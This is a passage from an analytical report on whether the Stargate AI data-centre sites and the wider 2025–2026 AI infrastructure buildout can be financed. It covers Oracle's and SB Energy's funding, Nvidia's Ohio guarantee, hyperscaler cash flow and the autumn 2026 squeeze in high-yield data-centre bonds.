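| Date | Event | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate launch | $500 billion | Announced |
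| July 2025 | Oracle's agreement with OpenAI | Over $300 billion | Committed |
| September 2025 | Five new sites | Nearly 7 GW | Announced |
| September 2025 | First Abilene building | 0.1 GW | Operating |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's lease in Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Committed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's leases in Ohio | 8 GW | Committed |
| August 2026 | Nvidia's guarantee for Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Committed, with conditions |
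| September 2026 | Six Abilene buildings | 0.6 GW | Operating |
| November 2026 | Oracle's share and bond sales | $19.9 billion | Drawn |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Oracle's agreement, for example, pays for several of the sites announced in September 2025.

### Did the money exist?

Within hours of the launch, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started a competing AI company, wrote that the backers "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site, where work had already begun. The Information then reported that OpenAI and SoftBank each planned to put in $19 billion.

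Those two contributions would have covered less than 8% of the total, so Musk was right that the backers hadn't secured $500 billion. But few sponsors have all the money on the day they announce a project. The word "immediately" was more misleading. Epoch AI estimates that the two Abilene buildings finished by the end of 2025 had cost about $7.8 billion. Counting unfinished work there and elsewhere would raise that figure, but all eight Abilene buildings together cost only about $31 billion.

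Altman's reply also showed that part of Stargate predated its announcement. Builders started clearing land in Abilene in May 2024, nearly eight months before the White House event. Like many corporate pledges, the $500 billion total included a project that was going ahead anyway.

Stargate became a name for a series of separate deals, each with its own landlord, chip owner and lenders. The backers never put $500 billion into a single fund that an outsider could check, so finding out whether Stargate has been financed requires checking each site.

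### Abilene

The developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each stage using satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
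| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The September 2026 figure is the firmest, because Oracle told investors that month that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI extrapolated the November figure by assuming that the last building would take as long as another building, which had needed about seven months to go from a certain stage of construction to full operation. On 20 November Oracle still described construction at the campus as close to completion, so some of the last 206 MW may not have been running yet. I estimate that Stargate's operating capacity was at least 0.62 GW and at most 0.82 GW.

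Epoch AI has overestimated progress at Abilene before. In April 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational, with a total site power of 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which matched only two buildings, and a later version of *OpenAI Stargate* halved its power estimate to 0.3 GW. The other two buildings looked finished from above, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are switched on.

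The Abilene campus will still reach its originally planned size of about 1.2 GW of site power, but without the expansion OpenAI had intended. The September 2025 announcement included another 600 MW nearby, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI's infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025), and Epoch AI describes a plan to take the whole site to 2.1 GW. By April 2026, OpenAI had decided to put that extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had agreed with Crusoe to take an adjacent 900 MW site. Stargate in Abilene will therefore be smaller than the expansion plan called for, but global computing capacity may not fall. Before subtracting the cancelled expansion from a global total, a forecaster should check whether Microsoft's site has already replaced it.

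### The sites that followed

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named sites in two Texas counties, New Mexico and Ohio, plus one in the Midwest that turned out to be in Wisconsin. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reports that they expected to add 7 GW within three years. A site in Michigan followed. Epoch AI lists these plans, in total site power:

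| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 |
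| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Early 2027 |

With Abilene, the sites add up to about 9.6 GW, close to the original 10 GW. Epoch AI found signs of work at all of them, a much better start than most energy projects in grid queues made. But it expects five of the seven, with 84% of the planned power, to finish in the last quarter of 2028, only weeks before the four years run out in January 2029. A delay of a few months, which would be normal for projects of this size, would leave most of Stargate unfinished at the deadline. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, to get its first power until 2029.

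OpenAI is likely to miss one of its targets. In September 2025 it said that Lordstown and Milam County could reach a combined 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* projects 214 MW of IT power at Lordstown by then. But the Milam County campus, which accounts for most of the 1.5 GW, had nothing running in November 2026 and probably won't be complete until late 2028. OpenAI's "could" wasn't a commitment, but a forecaster who took the date literally would have been wrong by well over a year.

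OpenAI has kept announcing sites, including a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia on which it said in July 2026 it would spend $30 billion (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). That is only about $9 billion per GW, so it almost certainly excludes the chips. If the 3.2 GW is total site power, Epoch AI's cost figures imply that servers and networks would add more than $60 billion.

OpenAI has halted its Stargate plans in Britain and Norway. The Norwegian project, at Narvik, was due to start with 230 MW. As with the Abilene expansion, these halts reduce OpenAI's future capacity, but their effect on total capacity depends on whether other tenants take the buildings.

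After the November elections, OpenAI was also considering lowering its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*. The stated reason was political opposition to data centres, not a lack of money.

### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The second figure is less than half the first, but it covers a shorter period, so the difference doesn't by itself show that OpenAI cut its plans.

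The different time periods could explain some or all of the difference. The $600 billion covers roughly five years, while Altman's $1.4 trillion covers eight. If spending were even, $875 billion of the $1.4 trillion would fall in the first five years, and $600 billion would be a cut of nearly a third. But OpenAI's spending is rising. If it rose by 23% a year, the first five years would account for almost exactly $600 billion, and there would have been no cut.

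The two figures may also count different things. Altman's total probably included arrangements like Nvidia's 10 GW letter of intent, which OpenAI was free to drop, while a forecast for investors should include only what the company expects to pay. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of either figure, so the size of any real reduction is unknown. For a forecast that ends in 2030, the $600 billion is the better starting point because it covers the same period and OpenAI gave it to prospective investors.

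Nvidia's estimate of its sales to OpenAI through 2030 is also about $600 billion, based on about 12 GW of existing and planned commitments, or 16 GW if it supports the whole Ohio campus. If both companies were measuring the same spending, OpenAI would have nothing left for buildings, electricity or other companies' chips. One explanation is that cloud companies buy much of the equipment at the start and OpenAI pays them back over many years, so some of its payments fall after 2030. Another is that Nvidia is describing sales it hopes for.

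Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI has shrunk more clearly. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead of the $100 billion in its letter of intent. Counting the letter as committed capital would have overstated OpenAI's funding by $70 billion.

### Ohio: 4.25, 8, 8.8 or 10 GW?

The largest addition to OpenAI's plans is the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, next to a former uranium enrichment plant. SoftBank's SB Energy will build and own it. In August 2026 OpenAI signed 17 leases there, each for 20 years, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032.

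The companies' filings and announcements settle what each of the project's reported sizes measures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4.25 GW | Computing capacity in Ohio that Nvidia's guarantee supports |
| 8 GW | Computing capacity in Ohio that OpenAI has leased |
| 8.8 GW | All the computing capacity SB Energy has under contract, in Ohio and Texas |
| 10 GW | New power generation planned for the Ohio campus |

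Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, breaks the 8.8 GW down into 8 GW in Ohio, 753 MW in Milam County and 50 MW at a site called Cosmos. SB Energy has added to the confusion by describing the Ohio project as a "10 GW AI data center complex" in a federal permit notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, although its partners use the 10 GW figure for the power supply.

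The 0.8 GW of computing capacity that SB Energy has under construction is separate from the first 0.8 GW in Ohio, which OpenAI expects to open in 2028. The capacity under construction is at Milam County and Cosmos, and the filing classifies all 8 GW in Ohio as contracted but not yet started.

### What Nvidia guaranteed

When reports of a $250 billion guarantee appeared in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading, according to Hong, as investors worried that the company was paying to create demand for its own chips. By 14 August the figure for the guarantee was below $120 billion, and three days later Nvidia settled on the $105 billion cap.

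Most of that reduction probably came from covering less of the campus. If the $250 billion covered all 8 GW, the same terms would have come to about $133 billion for 4.25 GW. On that assumption, $117 billion of the $145 billion cut came from leaving out nearly half of the site, and the other $28 billion came from better terms for Nvidia. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has to find another guarantor if Nvidia doesn't use its option to support the rest of the campus.

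The guarantee has nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to begin in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent, and a new tenant or a sale brings in less than an agreed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference, much as Broadcom would on Anthropic's chip loan.

OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays out. But State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent. The article also doubts that anyone could easily find a new tenant for 4.25 GW in rural Ohio just after a leading AI company had collapsed. Nvidia answers that its chips suit many customers, so cloud companies or other AI labs could take over the capacity. That would be plausible if OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes, but much less so if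 the cause was a fall in demand for AI.

The guarantee looks generous to lenders once the buildings are open. SB Energy plans to spend about $20 billion per GW, or $84 billion for the 4.25 GW, which is less than Nvidia's $105 billion cap. But part of the cap is for power payments, and Nvidia didn't state the minimum value for each phase in its August announcement.

The guarantee also ends if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In return for Nvidia's support, only Nvidia equipment can go into the buildings, with limited exceptions.

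### What SB Energy still has to raise

SB Energy began as a renewable power developer in 2019 and moved into data centres only in 2025. Its $439 billion backlog, almost all of it future rent, is about 2,000 times its 2025 revenue. "No data center capacity is currently in operation," it wrote in its September filing, as quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026). About nine-tenths of its contracted capacity is in Ohio, so most of the backlog depends on an unprofitable tenant renting a campus that SB Energy hasn't started building.

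To earn the backlog, SB Energy expects to spend $176 billion over about six years. At the end of September 2026 it had $1 billion of unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of debt. Until May its largest project financing was a $999 million loan for a 50 MW site in Austin, according to the law firm Milbank (2026). The loan came to about $20 million per megawatt, in line with the planned cost per megawatt of the whole portfolio. Lenders have therefore shown that they will finance a small SB Energy data centre almost completely, but the Ohio campus would need more than 150 loans of that size.

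In September SB Energy filed to sell about $5 billion of shares, but it has postponed the sale. Even with the $3 billion that Nvidia has agreed to invest in the company, the sale would have covered less than 5% of the planned spending on the campus. The delay still matters because lenders normally want the owner to put in its own money first. Nvidia was also supposed to invest half of its $3 billion alongside the share sale, so that half is probably delayed too.

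SB Energy's main customers are also its investors. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in January 2026, and OpenAI holds warrants (rights to buy shares) valued at $5.5 billion. OpenAI therefore profits if SB Energy's shares rise, and the main reason to buy those shares is that OpenAI leases from the company. The leases are just as binding, but investments from companies that benefit from the project are weaker evidence of its prospects than a loan from an unconnected bank would be.

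The power supply has no financing either. The first 0.8 GW can mostly use existing grid equipment, but the other 7.2 GW needs new generation, including the planned $33 billion gas plant, which would supply about 9.2 GW. SB Energy's permit notice refers to an award of funding for the plant under the US-Japan trade agreement, while its share-sale filing describes the plant as not yet financed, built or contracted. These can both be true, since an award under a trade agreement isn't a signed loan. Another SoftBank company is developing the plant, so SB Energy doesn't control the power that nine-tenths of its largest project depends on.

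SB Energy's customers have to provide the chips. At the prices Nvidia expects for the first 4.25 GW, filling 8 GW once would cost $280–380 billion. Adding about $157 billion for the data centres brings the Ohio campus to roughly $440–530 billion, about as much as was announced for all of Stargate in January 2025. State of AI mentions reports of separate talks about up to $350 billion to pay for the chips, but Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover the chips.

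### Oracle's "fully funded" contract

Oracle has the largest role in the original Stargate sites. Its 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers 4.5 GW of new capacity and is worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites*.

On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had "all the funding we need" to carry out the contract (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*). At the start of the month it had raised $9.9 billion from shares and $10 billion from bonds, after expenses. The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65%. The top rate is slightly higher than the one investors received in June on the Anthropic chip notes that had no guarantor.

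Oracle can't have meant that it already had enough cash to build everything. By Epoch AI's cost figures, servers and networks for Shackelford County alone would cost about $36 billion, nearly twice what Oracle had just raised. The rest of its plan relies on suppliers that let it pay later, customers that supply their own hardware or pay in advance, and its own profits. Oracle expects to generate more cash than it spends from the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in December 2027, and to produce at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029.

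"Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle thinks it won't have to sell more shares or take on more net debt for this purpose before mid-2030. Oracle also says that its supplier financing is in place and that delivery doesn't depend on further talks. This is good evidence against an early funding shortfall at the Oracle sites, and much stronger than a press release, because investors had already paid the $20 billion.

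The statement doesn't settle all of Stargate's financing. The $20 billion limit excludes refinancing of existing debt, so Oracle still needs lenders to renew their loans. The developers that own the buildings need their own financing, which at least one of them, Related Digital in Michigan, has. SoftBank's sites in Milam County and Lordstown, and the campus in southern Ohio, aren't part of Oracle's contract. Above all, Oracle's plan works only if OpenAI pays. The contract averages more than $60 billion a year, and if OpenAI paid late or asked for less, Oracle would lose part of the income meant to fund the later stages.

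### Judging the record so far

None of the seven original American sites is publicly known to have failed to find financing, and no one has abandoned a campus after lenders financed it. Either could still happen, because most of the spending lies ahead. Delay is the most common problem. Milam County is behind the schedule that OpenAI suggested, and Project Jupiter probably is too. OpenAI has also scaled back its plans in three places, dropping the Abilene expansion and halting the projects in Britain and Norway.

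A supporter could fairly call this a success. Most announced energy projects never reached construction, but builders had started work on 9.6 GW of Stargate sites within 15 months of the launch. Abilene went from cleared land to six working buildings in a little over two years. It was reasonable to doubt the funding in January 2025, but Oracle still raised $20 billion in November 2026, at a high price.

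A sceptic would reply that all the capacity now running is at the Abilene campus, which Crusoe began building before the announcement. None of the sites started since then had opened by the latest reports. Abilene's 0.62–0.82 GW of computing corresponds to about 0.9–1.2 GW of site power, or 9–12% of the original target, after almost half the time allowed. While the original sites were still unfinished, OpenAI took on another 8 GW in Ohio, where the landlord has never opened a data centre and neither the power plant nor the chips have financing.

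The favourable reading is more convincing for the seven original sites, and the sceptical reading for Ohio. Oracle is a large company that has raised money and says it can finish its sites, so I expect most of their capacity to open, though much of it in 2029 or later. In Ohio, the first 0.8 GW has a tenant, a guarantor and access to the existing grid. The other 7.2 GW should count for far less in a forecast until someone finances the gas plant.

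The next evidence should come from Shackelford County, where construction began in the third quarter of 2025. Vantage planned to hand over the first building in late 2026. If Oracle gets chips running there in early 2027, that will be the first proof that the partners can finish a large campus they started after the White House announcement.

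## Can lenders and shareholders carry the whole buildout?

Oracle may well have the money to finish its Stargate sites. But Oracle, Meta, Anthropic's suppliers and dozens of smaller developers are raising money from many of the same investors, so financing every project at once could be much harder than financing any one of them.

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that global spending on data centres would total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and that more than half would have to come from outside capital instead of the big technology companies' own cash. That total now looks too low. The five largest American builders invested about $448 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up plans for $720–740 billion in 2026 at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the industry expects about $1.3 trillion in 2027. These figures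 come to almost $2.5 trillion for the first three of those four years, though some of the money pays for warehouses and other things besides data centres. Some forecasts have been much lower. As recently as July, FactSet (2026) put five hyperscalers' spending at just over $900 billion in fiscal 2028.

### The quarter when spending passed cash flow

Epoch AI found that between spring 2023 and early 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) grew by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The five companies together would then have negative free cash flow and would need savings or outside money to pay for some of their investment.

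The big tech companies' combined capital spending passed their operating cash flow on schedule, in the third quarter. Free cash flow was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to 王, while Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, for a total of about −$26 billion. That total excludes Oracle, whose spending had already passed its cash flow by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's trends had spending passing cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, so it happened early at both. The Chinese financial site CFi reports that the four companies' capital spending rose 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow rose only 10%.

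A single quarter's free cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and stocked up on TPU chips to sell to other companies, which reduced its free cash flow, although it would have been negative even without the fine. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because outside developers delivered data centres late, which increased its surplus.

All five companies are profitable, and all except Oracle hold large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. S&P expects the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. But any company that borrows instead of paying from its own cash has to accept the interest rates the bond market sets.

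Capital spending should take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). If that cash flow is therefore about $730 billion, and it grows by 10–23% in 2027, the companies will have $800–900 billion for $1.3 trillion of spending and will need roughly $400–500 billion from other sources. *Data centers run on debt* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of debt in 2027, which would roughly fill the gap. But investors would have to buy about 50% more debt than hyperscalers had issued in 2026 by early November.

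### From the safest money to the riskiest

Hyperscalers spend their own cash first, because no lender has to approve it. They then issue investment-grade bonds, which they repay from company-wide profits. By 5 November, hyperscalers had issued $296 billion of debt in 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year. They can also sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion. A company never has to repay shareholders, but selling new shares reduces its existing owners' stakes, and nervous investors may refuse to buy a newcomer's shares for months.

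Developers with weaker finances borrow against a lease instead. Banks provide many of these project loans and usually sell parts of them to other lenders, while private credit funds keep theirs until the borrower repays. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit lending.

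Companies also sold $37 billion of riskier, high-yield bonds for US data centres in the first nine or ten months of 2026, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which summarises a Forbes article. The riskiest debt here is the unsecured borrowing of neoclouds, which gives lenders no claim on particular buildings or chips. CoreWeave, a neocloud, had $35.6 billion of debt of all kinds at the end of June 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

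When money becomes scarce, the riskiest borrowers lose funding first. Imagine that investors have $100 billion to lend, with $60 billion going to hyperscalers and $40 billion to developers and neoclouds. If the hyperscalers then want $80 billion, most investors will lend to them first because they are the most likely to repay. A one-third increase in hyperscaler borrowing therefore halves the funding left for the weaker companies. In practice, higher interest rates attract some extra money, so weak borrowers usually pay much more before they are shut out.

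### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, sold similar bonds before and after the market turned. The bitcoin miner CleanSpark sold its own between the two.

| Date | Developer | Tenant | Amount | Interest rate | Price per $100 of debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Applied Digital | CoreWeave | $1.59 billion | 7% | $100 | 7% |
| September 2026 | CleanSpark | Meta | $2.28 billion | 7.875% | $98.50 | 8.25% |
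| December 2026 | Applied Digital | Meta | $1.49 billion | 8.5% | $95.61 | About 9.6% |

The yield is what an investor earns each year at the price paid. It is higher than the interest rate when a bond sells at a discount, because the investor pays less than $100 and gets $100 back at the end. (The 9.6% assumes that Applied Digital repays its December bonds after five years.)

CleanSpark (2026) announced its debt sale on 18 September. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that the company also had to agree to repay some of the principal in instalments. A tenant as strong as Meta would once have reassured investors, but they now wanted extra compensation for the risk of construction delays. All four high-yield data-centre deals since July had sold at some kind of discount, compared with three of the ten before that, according to Morgan Stanley figures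 in Wallstreetcn's summary of the report.

Demand was still strong at the right price. Investors ordered about $10 billion of CleanSpark's bonds, more than four times the amount on sale, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). At the end of September, The Information knew of no borrower that had withdrawn a major deal.

Banks were also becoming more careful, according to The Information's sources, who named Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ. All three had helped arrange loans for Stargate sites. In September Oracle had told the developer of its New Mexico campus that delays in power supply might excuse Oracle from some of its obligations. People familiar with the loan said Oracle would have to pay rent even if the power never came, but one banker still expected some lenders to ask for stronger protection in future.

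CoreWeave's bonds fell furthest. Bonds the company issued in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by the week ending 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), which cites Reuters. The average high-yield bond yielded 8.41% that week, an 18-month high (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026)). On 6 November CNBC reported that a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16%. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) relays that insuring the company's debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. A yield of 16% implies a price of about $78 per $100 of debt, and *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026) gives prices as low as the mid-70s on 15 October.

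The fall didn't raise CoreWeave's payments on its existing bonds, because their interest rate is fixed. But new investors would expect a similar return, so the company could hardly afford to sell more bonds. On 26 November Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, reported that banks were preparing a cheaper multibillion-dollar loan, at around 7%, that relied on Meta's credit. The gap of about nine percentage points between the two rates suggests that lenders distrusted CoreWeave much more than they distrusted AI data centres in general.

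After September, the market for new high-yield AI bonds closed for about two months. Politics probably contributed. Two days after the November elections, in which opponents of data centres did well, the main US share indexes had their largest-ever one-day losses in market value. Yet hyperscalers borrowed $67 billion between late October and 5 November, while weaker companies waited to borrow.

### The Nscale contract

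Share sales also became harder. SB Energy postponed its sale, and news outlets reported on 3 December that Nscale had moved its own from 2026 to 2027, probably March. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to unsteady investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway.

Nscale's $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic from West Virginia is probably the largest clear example of a signed deal without committed financing. The first 2 GW should open in 2028. But when Nscale filed its prospectus in September, no one had made a binding promise to finance the campus, and Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses certain milestones (李, *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*). Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion from lenders and shareholders. It had $5.5 billion of debt in November (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing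 shows $5.5bn of debt*), and its revenue in the first half of the year was only $141 million.

The contract should help Nscale borrow, but less than a lease without such conditions would, because lenders want to know that Anthropic will stay and it can leave if they take too long. A forecaster should therefore count the 2 GW as planned capacity with a customer, not as a financed project.

Nscale lost an important customer in April, when OpenAI left its projects in Norway and Britain. Microsoft then took over the Norwegian site, and Google planned to take OpenAI's place in the British one. The computing capacity may therefore survive in both countries without OpenAI.

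### What still got financed

Larger companies kept raising large sums. In late October lenders agreed to provide $63 billion for Anthropic's chips, and in November Oracle raised almost $20 billion. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. That sale raised more than twice as much as all the high-yield bonds in the Forbes count. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

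The high-yield market reopened on 7 December, when Applied Digital and other developers returned (the Korean news service Newspim, citing Bloomberg). Applied Digital's new bonds will pay for a 150 MW building in Louisiana that Meta has leased. The sale is expected to close around 11 December (secwatch.observer, *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes*, 2026). Some of the proceeds will repay a short-term bridge loan that the company took out on 20 November, so the closed market made the project more expensive but did not leave the company without funds.

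Money was therefore available in early December, but Applied Digital paid about 2.6 percentage points more than in June, even though Meta is a much stronger tenant than CoreWeave. The December rate was close to the one from a year earlier, when the company borrowed at around 10% in November 2025 (Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*), so the low rates in June may have been more unusual than the higher ones in December.

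Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending in 2027–2030 by 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per GW, the $515 billion difference would have paid for about 12 GW. Hyperscalers may still build some of that capacity, because they can buy chips that neoclouds can't afford. The note also lists power and permits among the reasons for the cut, so the cut doesn't reflect a shortage of money alone.

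### When a loan costs 11% instead of 7%

The effect on a single project depends on how much rent is left after interest. In a hypothetical example, a developer borrows $800 million and puts in $200 million to pay for a $1 billion data-centre building. The building earns $120 million a year after running costs, and the lenders want $40 million of the loan repaid each year. The table shows the first year, in millions of dollars.

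| | Loan at 7% | Loan at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent after running costs | $120 | $120 |
| Interest | $56 | $88 |
| Left after interest | $64 | $32 |
| Loan repayment | $40 | $40 |
| **Left for the developer** | **$24** | **−$8** |

If borrowing costs 11%, the developer can't cover the payments from rent. At 9.6%, the return Applied Digital's investors earned in December, the developer would have $3 million left after the payments. The Information similarly reports that a project needing a 12% return stops making financial sense once borrowing costs get close to 12%.

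Most lenders would notice the problem before signing. If they required income of at least 1.5 times the interest, they would lend at most $727 million at 11%, leaving the developer $73 million short even though the construction cost hadn't changed.

The tenant might agree to pay more rent to offset higher interest. For a 1 GW campus with $12 billion of buildings and power equipment, four extra percentage points of interest on a loan for 80% of that amount add $384 million a year. That is less than 5% of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs to own and run each year once it has chips, so an AI company that badly needs computing could cover it. Higher interest rates are therefore most dangerous to developers who have already agreed to a fixed rent or have no tenant yet.

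### The same tenants behind many loans

Financing ten campuses does less to spread a lender's risk if they all depend on the same tenant. If each campus has a 10% chance of failing and the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least half of them fail is about 1 in 600. But if all ten depend on one tenant with a 10% chance of going bankrupt, the chance of losing all of them is 1 in 10, even though an average of one campus in ten fails in both cases.

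The real market is closer to the second case than the variety of borrowers suggests. An investor who bought into the financing of Hyperion, CleanSpark and Applied Digital's Louisiana building, and into CoreWeave's new loan, would hold the debt of four separate borrowers that all rely on Meta. 李 reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's $103 billion in contracts. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta together provide about half the revenue of Nebius, another neocloud.

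Nvidia has financial ties to many of the weaker companies. It owns part of Nscale, sells it chips and supports about $860 million of its lease payments. In September it joined a $3.1 billion fundraising for Nscale, $1 billion of which took the form of convertible notes or non-voting shares. Nvidia can easily afford that support, even on top of its much larger guarantee in Ohio. But as with Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic, the companies could need Nvidia's help just as its own sales are falling.

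Insurers are also exposed. In *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, Hoffman (2026) describes a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and payments tied to milestones, in which one failure can cause losses for several backers. A late power connection could delay a building and its rent, which might then stop the next loan payment.

Shared tenants should widen a forecaster's range without necessarily changing its midpoint. Most of the campuses that Anthropic and OpenAI have leased could get financing if both companies keep growing, but many could lose it within the same few months if either falters, so it would be a mistake to treat the campuses' outcomes as independent.

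### Is the debt a danger to the wider economy?

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), called the risks to the economy and the financial system "moderate", partly because most lenders had little at stake. About a fifth of private credit funds had lent to AI-related companies, and those loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending.

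They were more worried about a mismatch between loan pricing and share prices. Private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Share prices implied that AI companies would earn exceptional profits. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much.

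Both groups could still be right. A lender receives the same interest whether a company does fairly well or extremely well, so it cares mainly about the chance of default. Shareholders also care about the chance of a huge success. An AI company could be about as likely to default as any other borrower but far more likely to become very valuable.

Bond investors have since demanded higher yields on AI debt. On 5 November, investment-grade AI bonds yielded 1.48 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, compared with 0.77 points for the rest of the market, MarketWatch reports. The gap is consistent with investors having been too relaxed in January, but some of it may reflect the number of AI bonds on offer.

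Lenders' exposure to AI companies has also grown. These companies' share of the main investment-grade bond index rose from 2.73% at the start of 2025 to 5.14% in late October 2026. Bank of America expects AI borrowing in the credit markets to grow by 31% in 2027, to about $685 billion, with almost all of the increase coming from private credit. That implies roughly $160 billion more private lending in 2027 than in 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues expected private loans to AI companies to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. If Bank of America is counting similar loans, these loans could pass $300 billion by the end of 2027.

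Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, told MarketWatch that the elections might slow construction but wouldn't change how many data centres eventually get built. He thinks a slower pace could give technology companies' revenue time to catch up. That would help lenders, but forecasts of computing capacity in 2028 would still have to be lower.

The BIS economists were also studying risks to the financial system, not whether announced capacity gets built. If a developer never gets its loan, no bank loses money, but the campus doesn't get built. A cautious credit market could therefore make a financial crisis less likely and a shortfall in announced capacity more likely.

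## Is it money or power that stops projects?

Tight credit can stop a campus, but many projects also lack electricity or permits. Epoch AI expects these physical limits to matter more than money over the next few years, and Ansar and colleagues also blame physical construction for most of the shortfall. Nscale's West Virginia project, however, suggests that money can be the obstacle, since it has land and a customer but still needs at least $30 billion. Forecasters need to know what is holding up each project, because cheaper loans won't help a site that is waiting for a gas pipeline.

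### Each one waits for the other

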